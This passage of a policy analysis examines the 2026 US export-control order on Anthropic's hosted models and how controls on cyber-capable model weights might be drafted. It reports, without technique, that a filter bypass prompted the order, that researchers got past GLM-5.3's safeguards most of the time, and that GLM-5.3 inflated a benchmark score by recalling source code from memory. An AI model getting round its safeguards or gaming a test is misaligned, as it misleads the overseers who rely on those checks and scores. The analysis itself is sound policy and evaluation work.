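Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

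The other is a BIS rule on military intelligence. It allows the bureau to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent letters of this general type to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, which calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

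Neither ground fits the order well. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but the order also covered a nurse in Canada and an engineer in Japan. The government could argue that a Chinese agency might use the models through a Canadian account, and Mayer Brown accepts that the risk of foreign military-intelligence interest has some basis in public facts. But if possible diversion were enough, BIS could apply any rule about a few countries worldwide.

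Four members of Congress from both parties questioned the other ground, the interim-controls power. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency review and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that the order had gone through no interagency review and that is-informed letters do not need one. That may be right for a letter under the military-intelligence rule, but it doesn't explain how the department could use the interim-controls power without taking the steps Congress required.

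The department did not rely on 4E091, which covered weights and not hosted access.

### Is hosted access an export?

For the order to be lawful as applied to Anthropic's ordinary customers, answering a foreigner's question has to count as exporting something.

BIS had answered a similar question about cloud computing in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. It said that letting foreign customers use software remotely is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and Mayer Brown notes that companies across the industry have relied on them.

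For foreigners inside the United States, the question is whether the company has "released" technology to them. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release must reveal the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes BIS's clarification that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is "theoretical or potential access". A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but never its weights, architecture or source code. The essay concludes that calling this a release is "a considerable stretch".

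The government's best reply is probably that access to a model's answers gradually gives away the technology. A laboratory can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies, giving it some of the same abilities. Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese laboratories of this practice, which is called distillation.

Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a program's machine-readable object code to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. By the same reasoning, a model's answer shouldn't count as a release just because answers can be used for distillation. The analogy is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export of software. However, distillation takes a very large number of queries,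 which a host can look for and block. The distillation argument might support a limit on bulk use, but it hardly supports barring a foreigner from asking one question.

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some answers are themselves controlled technology. If a model explains how to develop intrusion software, the explanation could fall under the US version of 4.E.1.c, and the customer has received it. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not any type of answer. A control on answers would also be much narrower than the order, because the 2021 licence exception already lets private customers in most countries receive such know-how.

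The result depends on what the foreign person actually gets:

| Situation | What the person receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| An Indian engineer on a work visa opens the weights file at Anthropic's office | The weights | Yes, if the weights are controlled technology |
| The same engineer asks Fable 5 a question | An answer | Not under BIS's earlier guidance |
| A company in Berlin uses Fable 5 over the internet | Answers | Not under BIS's earlier guidance |
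| A customer abroad receives a complete program for running spyware from a model | A program that may fit the US version of 4.D.4 | Probably, for that program |

The department therefore had a reasonable case for restricting foreign staff who handle the weights, but a weak one for restricting ordinary customers, whom the order affected most. Rozenshtein points out a practical problem with restricting staff as well: shutting out foreign researchers could remove some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

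A bill before Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would fill the gap by letting BIS require licences when a foreign person reaches a controlled item "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service". The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and it was still pending in the Senate Banking Committee when Lutnick withdrew the order. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. A bill that only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what an older law means, but the margin shows how widely members believed there was a gap. Even if the bill became law, BIS would have to show that a particular model was a controlled item.

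The Treasury's sanctions powers already cover some cloud services sold to Russia. However, those powers come from a different statute, which protects "informational materials", and an AI model's answers may qualify.

### The lawsuit

A court could have settled some of these questions. On 23 June, the American legal software company Legion LegalTech sued the government in federal court in Washington. Its platform depended on Fable 5, and it had employees in Canada. Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and asked the judge to cancel it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) and The Next Web (2026). Legion also raised the argument about informational materials.

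Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so *Legion LegalTech v. United States* left no ruling on hosted access. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (quoted in Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). A similar order that ended as quickly might also go unreviewed, because the customer would have its service back before a judge could decide.

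### The security experts' letter

On 14 June, two days after the order, a group of security professionals published an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the effort. Other signatories included Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the software security company Veracode, the computer scientist Paul Vixie, and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The letter had more than 40 signatures that evening and eventually over 100.

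The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. They described the work in the Amazon report as secure code review, which other models could also do, and warned that the order would hurt defenders more than attackers.

At least one veteran of the Wassenaar dispute signed. Moussouris compared the order directly with the 2013 controls, whose wording had also covered work that defenders do every day. The two are similar because finding a flaw to fix it takes the same skill as finding it to break in. But the 2013 controls threatened to slow the exchange of information between people, while the 2026 order removed access to a tool. Defenders could still send each other bug reports and use other models.

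The letter is good evidence of how security professionals expected the order to affect their work, but weaker evidence about the bypass, because Moussouris was apparently the only signatory who had read the report. Some of the other signatories run companies that use or sell AI tools, so they had a commercial reason to want the models back.

### The case for acting

The government's case starts with Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 can outdo almost every human expert at breaking into software. If that is right, a failure of Fable 5's filters would give that ability to anyone with an account. The bypass that Amazon found may have exposed only minor abilities, but officials couldn't know on the first day whether someone would soon extend it. Anthropic itself had warned that no model was likely to be fully resistant to such bypasses.

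The need for speed also supports the government's case, because a public draft would have told attackers that a weakness existed and left it open for months. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) oppose the order, but in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* they concede that a control could be justifiable if a model's guardrails failed and gave a hostile actor an advantage against banks or infrastructure.

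This case is strongest for the first few days. Because Anthropic hosted the models, it could watch for misuse and change the filters for every user at once. It already kept customer data for 30 days to investigate bypasses. A short pause to examine the Amazon report would have addressed most of the concern. The government could have asked for one without treating every foreign user as an export destination, though by Sacks's account officials did ask and Anthropic refused.

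### New capability or any capability

The dispute over the bypass was partly about the purpose of controls. Under one approach Hoefer describes, a government controls a model only if the model gives an adversary abilities that are not already available elsewhere. Under the other, the government controls any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have the same ability.

Anthropic's defence relied on the first approach, citing tests in which cheaper and older models could find the same flaws. An official who took the second approach would consider those tests irrelevant. If Fable 5 could help an attacker, the official would want to control it, and would want to control GPT-5.5 for the same reason.

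Controlling an ability that anyone can download elsewhere hurts American companies and their allies a great deal and denies an adversary little. But nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may act too late. Hoefer points out that officials can check whether an ability is present by testing one model, but need up-to-date knowledge of models all over the world to decide whether it is new. Agencies may therefore drift towards the broader approach of controlling any model that has the ability, because it is easier to run.

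However, the first approach does not clearly favour Anthropic. The company compared what the bypass had produced with what other models could produce, but officials were worried about the whole model behind the filters, which Anthropic itself described as the best in the world at this work. If the bypass could have unlocked the model's full abilities, Fable 5 would have offered something new. Outsiders still cannot check how much the bypass could unlock.

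BIS took the first approach in 2025, when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. In 2026 the department did not say which approach it was using, and its conduct does not fully match either. Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against any dangerous ability. The four members of Congress asked whether the ability was unique to Anthropic's models and whether officials had tested others by the same standard.

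A new-capability test also has to account for changes in the market. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order and advertised access without borders, and a Japanese laboratory promoted its model as free of the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser present these releases as responses to the order. The advertising may have been a response, but training a model takes much longer than a day. The releases do show that customers had alternatives, and Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months. If she was right, a control based on new capability would have needed to expire early.

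### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic in the letter that ended the controls, Frenkel and Swanson reported in the New York Times. The company would look for and address security risks in its models, work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

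Anthropic published a more detailed list of its own:

- It would give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them.
- It would quickly tell officials about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and a significant amount of computing for joint research.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

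Some of these commitments continued work Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. The order covered two models, but the commitments extend to future ones, so the department got more than it had originally demanded. It is unclear how binding they are, since the department's main recourse if Anthropic breaks them seems to be sending another letter.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. It admitted that the filter would block harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 would pass those requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Moussouris objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that such work is what defenders do every day, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. Her complaint is plausible, but neither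 she nor Anthropic gave figures for how much defensive work the filter interrupts.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners also began drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses. It would score how much a bypass lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to discover. The first criterion is a version of the new-capability test, so if governments adopt the scale, they will have accepted much of Anthropic's argument from June.

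Other developers also came under pressure. On the day of the partial release, OpenAI limited three of its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners after talks with officials, though it said it did not want this to become normal practice. S&P Global reported that Kessler told the House committee the industry had now seen that BIS could restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignored the June executive order. The scheme remains formally voluntary, but a company that declines to take part now has reason to expect BIS to restrict its models.

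### A public draft and a private letter

Commerce had handled its 2015 proposal on hacking tools very differently:

| | 2015 proposal | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Draft rule for all exporters | Letter to one company |
| Publication | BIS published the draft | Bloomberg published the letter four days later |
| Start of the duty | Never | Immediately |
| Outside views | 264 comments before any duty began | An open letter, questions from Congress and a lawsuit afterwards |
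| End | BIS withdrew the draft after 70 days | Lutnick withdrew the order after 18 days, in return for commitments |

The 2015 procedure was slower, but the draft never stopped an export, and the comments showed BIS where its wording would do harm. In 2026, the department learned about its order's effects only after they had happened. If it had talked to a few engineers early on, it would have learned that Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, and that a limit on foreign users would therefore cut off everyone.

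*Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security research policy, argued during the dispute that defenders won their Wassenaar exemptions because experts publicly debated where to draw the technical line. That is largely true, though the debate took four years and the US rule took another four. A government facing a dangerous bypass cannot wait that long, but it could send a letter first and publish a rule soon afterwards, as BIS has often done with chips. Mayer Brown suggested telling all developers which technical features concern the government by using 0Y521, a holding category in the US control list for items that do not yet have their own entry.

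BIS did not take that step for models, even when it rewrote its chip rules in November 2026. Kessler had told Congress in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

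## Writing an agreed control for cyber-capable model weights

The Wassenaar list has never had an entry written for model weights, and the US list has not had one since November 2026. A cyber-capable model is one that finds security flaws and writes working exploits at a level that worries governments. A member state that wants to control such a model's weights must either fit them under the 2013 entries on intrusion software or persuade other states to adopt new text.

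### What the 2013 entries cover

SIPRI finds that a weights file could be either software or technology, and a different entry applies to each. As software, it would fall under 4.D.4 if it were "specially designed or modified" to generate intrusion software. As technology, it would fall under 4.E.1.c, which covers know-how for developing intrusion software and has no "specially designed" test.

The technology entry looks broader but is poorly suited to model weights. If the usual limit applies, it covers only the know-how "required" for the controlled function. An exporter can remove the controlled chapter from a manual and send the rest, but can't divide a weights file this way. The numbers that help a model write exploits also help it write ordinary programs, so an official would have to control the whole file or none of it.

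The classification matters less when a vendor ships the model inside an attack product. Such a product might include a program that gives the model a target, runs its exploits and manages the machines it breaks into. That program is software in the ordinary sense, and 4.D.4 covers it if the vendor built it for attacks.

For weights on their own, most of the difficulty comes from the term "specially designed". The US definition excludes software developed for general purposes, and developers want a general-purpose model to write code, answer questions and do much else. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows how hard it is to infer design from ability. Z.ai said that the model's cyber abilities advanced faster than expected during post-training, when a developer refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes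 AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A company can hardly have specially designed a model for a level of skill that surprised it. A sceptical official might reply that a developer who includes hacking exercises in post-training is aiming for the skill at least in part, but the text doesn't specify how large a part is enough.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for a particular task, is an easier case. In the US version of 4.D.4, which Akin Gump reproduces, "specially designed" is a defined term but "modified" has its ordinary meaning. A company that fine-tunes a general model on exploits has modified it to generate intrusion software. If weights are software and the company keeps them private, the entry probably covers the fine-tuned weights.

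The entry could therefore require a licence for a mediocre model specialised in writing exploits but not for a general model that writes better ones. It could also cover a fine-tuned model that a security firm uses to prove flaws in its customers' products, since 4.D.4 applies regardless of the user's motive. The public-domain exclusion would exempt either of these specialised models once someone had published it.

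Catch-all controls fill only a small part of the gap. They cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons projects and, according to SIPRI, can also cover a military end use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. Neither category includes a criminal group that wants to break into hospitals or an intelligence service in a country without an embargo.

SIPRI wants governments to publish guidance on how "specially designed" and "required" apply to AI. That would help exporters, and it could settle whether weights are software. But guidance can't bring general-purpose models under 4.D.4 without broadening "specially designed" for every other product on the list. The members would need a new entry to control those models.

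### Four tests on four transfers

SIPRI does suggest new Wassenaar or EU entries for particular sensitive AI technologies, with technical parameters that would make models easier to classify. Its example is facial recognition, so the drafting for hacking remains to be done. An entry could identify the weights it controls in at least four ways:

- **Designed purpose:** someone designed or modified the model to write exploits.
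- **Training compute:** the training took more than a set number of operations, such as the 10^26 in 4E091.
- **Measured cyber capability:** the model scores above a set level in an agreed hacking test.
- **End use or end user:** the exporter knows, or officials have told it, that the recipient is a hostile agency or will break into systems without their owners' permission.

The table shows how each test would apply to the same four transfers if the entry covered only weights files and kept the public-domain exclusion. The first and third rows involve the same general-purpose model, which an American company owns. It took more than 10^26 operations to train and writes exploits well. The second row involves a smaller model that its developer fine-tuned to write exploits.

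| Transfer | Designed purpose | Training compute | Measured capability | End use or end user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights sent to an allied laboratory | No licence: the model is general | Licence | Licence | No licence, unless the exporter has reason to distrust the laboratory |
| Exploit-writing model posted publicly | Meets the test, but publication exempts it | Misses the threshold, and publication exempts it | Meets the test, but publication exempts it | No licence: the developer doesn't know who will download it |
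| Hosted access sold to a foreign bank's defenders | No licence: no weights move | No licence: no weights move | No licence: no weights move | No licence: no weights move |
| Model-written bug report emailed abroad | Outside the entry | Outside the entry | Outside the entry | Outside the entry |

*Author's analysis.*

The table shows licences only for the allied laboratory, probably the least worrying recipient. Posting the weights publicly could let anyone obtain them, yet it needs no licence under any of the tests. The choice of test therefore matters less than whether to keep the public-domain exclusion and whether to cover hosted access.

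If the drafters dropped the exclusion, the designed-purpose and measured-capability tests would both cover the posted model. The compute test would still miss it because fine-tuning takes so little computing. An end-user test wouldn't work either, since a developer who posts a file has no customer to check.

If the entry were extended to hosted access, a bank that only wants to protect itself would need a licence under the compute and capability tests. Under an end-user test, it would not. This test suits hosted access better than any other kind of transfer because the provider knows who is paying and can monitor what the customer does.

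A developer could also avoid a designed-purpose test by calling its product a coding model. A compute test would have the same weaknesses as 4E091, and an end-user test would have those of the EU's 2021 catch-all. SIPRI still favours more end-use controls for certain high-risk destinations and users, where someone might misuse a model or pass it on.

### Can officials measure hacking ability?

Measured capability is the closest proxy for the danger, and governments have started to measure it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from ExploitBench, a test in which a model receives a known vulnerability and has to develop a complete exploit for it. Two governments can evidently agree on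 a test and publish the result together, but turning that test into a legal threshold is harder.

Chance can decide which side of a benchmark threshold a model falls on. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic gave GLM-5.3 and its own Claude Mythos Preview 410 attempts each on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times, or 12.2 per cent, and Mythos Preview 56 times, or 13.7 per cent. A threshold of 13 per cent would therefore control Mythos Preview but not GLM-5.3. But the margin of error on each figure is about 3 percentage points either way, even if every attempt is independent, so a second run could easily reverse the order.

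The choice of test also affects how far behind the frontier a model appears to be. CAISI combined several benchmarks and put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that on a different index, used by the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Both estimates are reasonable, so the control needs to specify which test exporters should use.

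High scores can also come from memory. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the testing company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A review of the transcripts found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original program can find the planted flaw by comparing the two versions. Its score may therefore overstate how well it would do on software it hasn't seen, such as a bank's private code. Cutting off its internet access doesn't prevent this, because the memory is in the weights.

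However, GLM-5.3 did well in another of Irregular's tests, which consisted of 13 simulated attacks with several dependent stages. It refused none of them and completed three at least once, which was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. "At least once" would be a poor legal standard, because it would cover a model that succeeds once in 300 tries as well as one that succeeds once in three. An entry would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools available, the time allowed and whether the testers first removed the model's safeguards. Testers should remove them, because anyone who holds the weights can do so.

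Making the test reliable also conflicts with being fair to exporters. If governments publish the test, its answers will end up in training data. If they keep it secret, companies can't check for themselves whether they need a licence, as exporters normally do. The practical solution is for a government institute to run the test before export, much as CAISI already tests some American developers' models before release. That would be far too slow for thousands of exploit writers but manageable for the few companies that train the most capable models.

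China may be trying a simpler measure. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that a draft published in October targets the highest-ranked models. A control based on rank never needs a new threshold, since better models push older ones down the list. But a model doesn't become safer when others overtake it, and a general ranking may be a poor measure of hacking ability.

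A workable entry would probably combine several criteria. Developers could be required to submit a model to an institute for testing if they trained it with more than a set amount of compute, or if it was a smaller model they had fine-tuned for hacking. Whether the entry covers the weights could then depend on the test results, and whether an export needs a licence could depend on who receives them. The American company could then send its weights to the allied laboratory without applying for a licence, provided the laboratory was on an agreed list and could protect the file.

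### Exemptions for defenders who use models

The exemptions that Wassenaar members agreed to in 2017 let people exchange technical information to report flaws and respond to attacks. They would cover much of what a model writes, but almost none of the ways a defender gets access to the model.

A researcher in Ohio might use a hosted American model to produce a bug report, then email it to a German lock maker. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that US export rules classify information by its content, whoever or whatever produced it. Because the report goes to the company responsible for fixing the bug, it gets the same exemption it would if she had written it herself.

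If the researcher lives in Poland, an earlier export takes place when the model's answer reaches her. According to Just Security, the company that runs the model is the most defensible candidate for exporter, even if a user tricks the model into answering. The answer isn't "published", since it goes to one person. The 2017 exemption doesn't apply because it covers reports to those responsible for a repair, and she only found the flaw. The 2021 US licence exception would generally allow the export to a private researcher in Poland, but other Wassenaar members don't have to offer a similar exception.

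Information about a flaw can also go the other way, from the user to the company running the model. A bank in Frankfurt that asks an American model to analyse an unrepaired flaw sends details to a company that isn't responsible for fixing it. If those details amount to know-how for developing intrusion software, the bank may be making a controlled export, even though it only wants help repairing the flaw.

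To cover such cases, the members would have to change the exemptions in several ways:

- They would have to include the finder of a flaw, and any service that the finder or the repairer uses to analyse it.
- They would have to cover the search for flaws as well as the report, as long as the system's owner has agreed to the search.
- They would have to apply to software and weights, since they now cover only technology.

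The need for the second change is already clear. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Claude Mythos Preview. Defenders who search on that scale can't ask an official about each flaw, and they have nothing to disclose when they start searching.

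The third change, an exemption for weights, is the riskiest. A bug report describes one flaw and is mostly useless to attackers once people install the fix, whereas weights can be used to write exploits for programs that don't exist yet. The exemption would therefore need conditions that the one for bug reports doesn't, such as secure storage and a ban on passing the file on. The US exception of 2021 could supply part of the wording, since it favours private users such as banks, insurers and medical institutions. Most banks would still be better off with hosted access, which lets them use the model without having to guard a dangerous file.

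### The encryption precedent

Governments had argued earlier over encryption software, which banks and spies both wanted. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Phil Zimmermann released the email encryption program PGP in 1991, copies spread abroad over the internet, and prosecutors investigated him for about three years without bringing charges. In 1996 the US government moved commercial encryption to the dual-use list. In 1998 the Wassenaar members freed mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from control, and in 2000 they dropped the key-length limit for such products. Encryption controls still exist, but Akin Gump's comparison shows that they now leave out a lot, including many products whose main function is not encryption. US exporters can classify many of the remaining products themselves and then export them under a licence exception.

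The key-length limit was as easy to check as training compute and much closer to what officials cared about. It failed because strong encryption was available everywhere and online commerce needed it. A capability threshold for weights could fail the same way if open models overtake it. The mass-market relief is harder to copy because it applies only if users can't easily change a product's cryptography, and anyone with a model's weights can retrain the model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Encryption also mainly protects the people who use it, so its spread did more for security than the spread of an exploit-writing model is likely to.

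### How weights differ from exploits

Weights are easier to control than exploits in some respects. Only a few companies can train a leading model, so officials can know each company by name, and these companies have lawyers and security staff to handle the paperwork.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, so governments can also act by controlling the chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese developers still trained frontier models largely on foreign chips, which they accessed through partners abroad. Some of the people consulted for the report put Huawei's chips about two generations behind. Chip controls can therefore slow even a developer whose government would never join a control on weights.

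The size of the files also makes weights easier to control than exploits. An exploit can fit in a short email, but a company can notice a terabyte leaving its machines. The company also has commercial reasons to guard its weights.

These advantages all depend on the developer keeping the weights private. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Every copy works as well as the original, and unlike a spyware customer, someone who holds a copy needs nothing more from the developer.

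Weights also stay useful to attackers longer than exploits do. A vendor can make an exploit useless by patching the flaw it relies on, but a model can find other flaws, so its value falls only gradually, as defenders use better models to secure their software.

Officials can supervise five or ten companies that train large models, but once a strong model is public, they can't supervise everyone who adapts it. Fine-tuning is cheap, and by early 2025 people had built at least 100,000 models on Meta's open-weight Llama series, according to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*.

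Closed weights are therefore better suited to export control than exploits were, though published weights are less suited to it. CAISI and Epoch AI estimate that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If that gap holds, even a perfect control on a closed model would delay the spread of its abilities by about that long. The extra time is useful if defenders use it to repair software. But a single annual round of Wassenaar talks lasts longer, so the members would have to agree on a general entry before the next dangerous model appeared.

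### Publishing weights and the First Amendment

To delay the spread longer than that, governments would have to restrict publication. In the United States, this would raise the constitutional objection that the Electronic Frontier Foundation made to the 2015 proposal on hacking tools. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

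The argument for treating weights as speech starts with *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over encryption exports in which an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers publish and study weights too. But people write source code for others to read, whereas weights come from a training run and nobody can read them in the same way.

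Even if weights are speech, the government might win. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because of what the program did when someone ran it. A model that writes exploits could do far more harm if misused than a program that copies films. But a licensing rule would apply to every covered model before publication, and US courts are more suspicious of such rules than of an order against one defendant.

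In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censorship board to decide quickly, and to go to court itself to justify a ban. US export licensing lacks similar protections. Congress has exempted most of it from ordinary judicial review, and a company that BIS refuses has to wait or give up. A rule on publishing weights would be easier to defend in court if it included a short deadline, a published test and final review by a judge. These protections would matter little for a company sending closed weights to one foreign customer, since that looks more like a sale than a publication.

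There are also practical objections. Just Security's article on open-source models argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access, and that determined users would still get copies through theft or intermediaries. It instead proposes an independently supervised assessment of each model before release, so that vetted researchers could study the riskiest models and everyone could download the rest. The assessment would be based on what the model can do and would apply at home as well as abroad. However, it would be domestic regulation, and other countries would have to adopt something similar for it to work.

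The same article describes a very different bill from Senator Josh Hawley, who proposed in early 2025 to ban all trade with China in AI models, including open ones. A ban on American exports could hardly stop people in China from downloading a file that was available everywhere else, and it would not affect models that Chinese companies publish.

### Who would have to agree

A Wassenaar entry on weights would need the consent of every member, including Russia, which has an obvious interest in access to models that can hack. Even if Russia agreed, the entry would not bind China, which is outside the Arrangement and publishes the most capable open-weight models. The US and UK governments tested the hacking skills of two open models in 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and both are Chinese.

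On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the national list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry wants to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and alter malicious software on their own. According to EconoTimes, China would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. The consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters have to register certain transfers until the ministries issue the final list.

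The draft resembles the abandoned American rule in important ways:

| | US entry 4E091 (2025–2026) | Chinese draft (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Private weights sent abroad | Licence, with an exception for companies from partner countries | Covered if the model contains listed technology |
| Hosted access | Not covered | Not covered |
| Published models | Not covered | Not covered if already public |
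| Hacking | One of the reasons for the rule, but not part of the test | Separate items for malicious code and vulnerability discovery |

The two governments arrived at much the same exclusions without any agreement, which suggests that a common text on closed weights is possible. Their aims only partly overlap. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who call the revision routine and want to stop core technology from leaving the country. The proposed prohibitions include models trained on sensitive national data, a concern unrelated to protecting foreign networks.

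It is also unclear whether the draft would stop the release of another model like GLM-5.3. The draft excludes technology that is already public, so the answer depends on how officials treat a first release. The ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports, which implies that at least some of them would need a licence. As with 4.D.4, it is unclear whether a general model that can write malicious code counts as technology for generating it.

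China faces political pressures both for and against controlling model weights. Asia Society reports that President Xi Jinping again praised open source and described AI as a public good, and that the heads of Chinese laboratories said they felt no official pressure to close their models. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Such limits would hurt Chinese companies. Open weights have been central to their industry since its rush to catch up with ChatGPT, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* says that people in the industry warned regulators about tighter controls.

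A plurilateral group could leave out both Russia and China, as the United States and its allies did when they controlled quantum computers. Such a group would probably be enough to control closed weights. The strongest closed models belong to American companies, so the group would control the supply from the start. Partners such as the UK, Japan and the EU states would mainly have to prevent the re-export of weights they had received. They would have a reason to join if members' laboratories and emergency response teams could receive weights without a licence. The United States wasted this incentive in its 2025 rule, which presumed refusal of licences even for companies from EU and NATO members such as Poland.

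The group could do much less about publication. If its members stopped their own companies from publishing the weights of exploit-writing models, users would turn to Chinese ones, and the group would lose the benefits of open research for little gain in security. To affect open weights, it would have to slow Chinese training through chip controls or reach an understanding with Beijing.

An understanding with China is conceivable because its networks are as exposed as anyone else's. AsiaOne reports that the abilities of models like Mythos have worried Beijing, and that in September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. They could use the dialogue to agree on something narrower than a control list, such as testing each new model for hacking ability and warning each other before a company publishes a dangerous one. Z.ai released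 GLM-5.3 on 14 August and posted its weights two weeks later. With a warning at release, defenders could have used the hosted model to look for flaws in their own systems before attackers could run a copy unsupervised.
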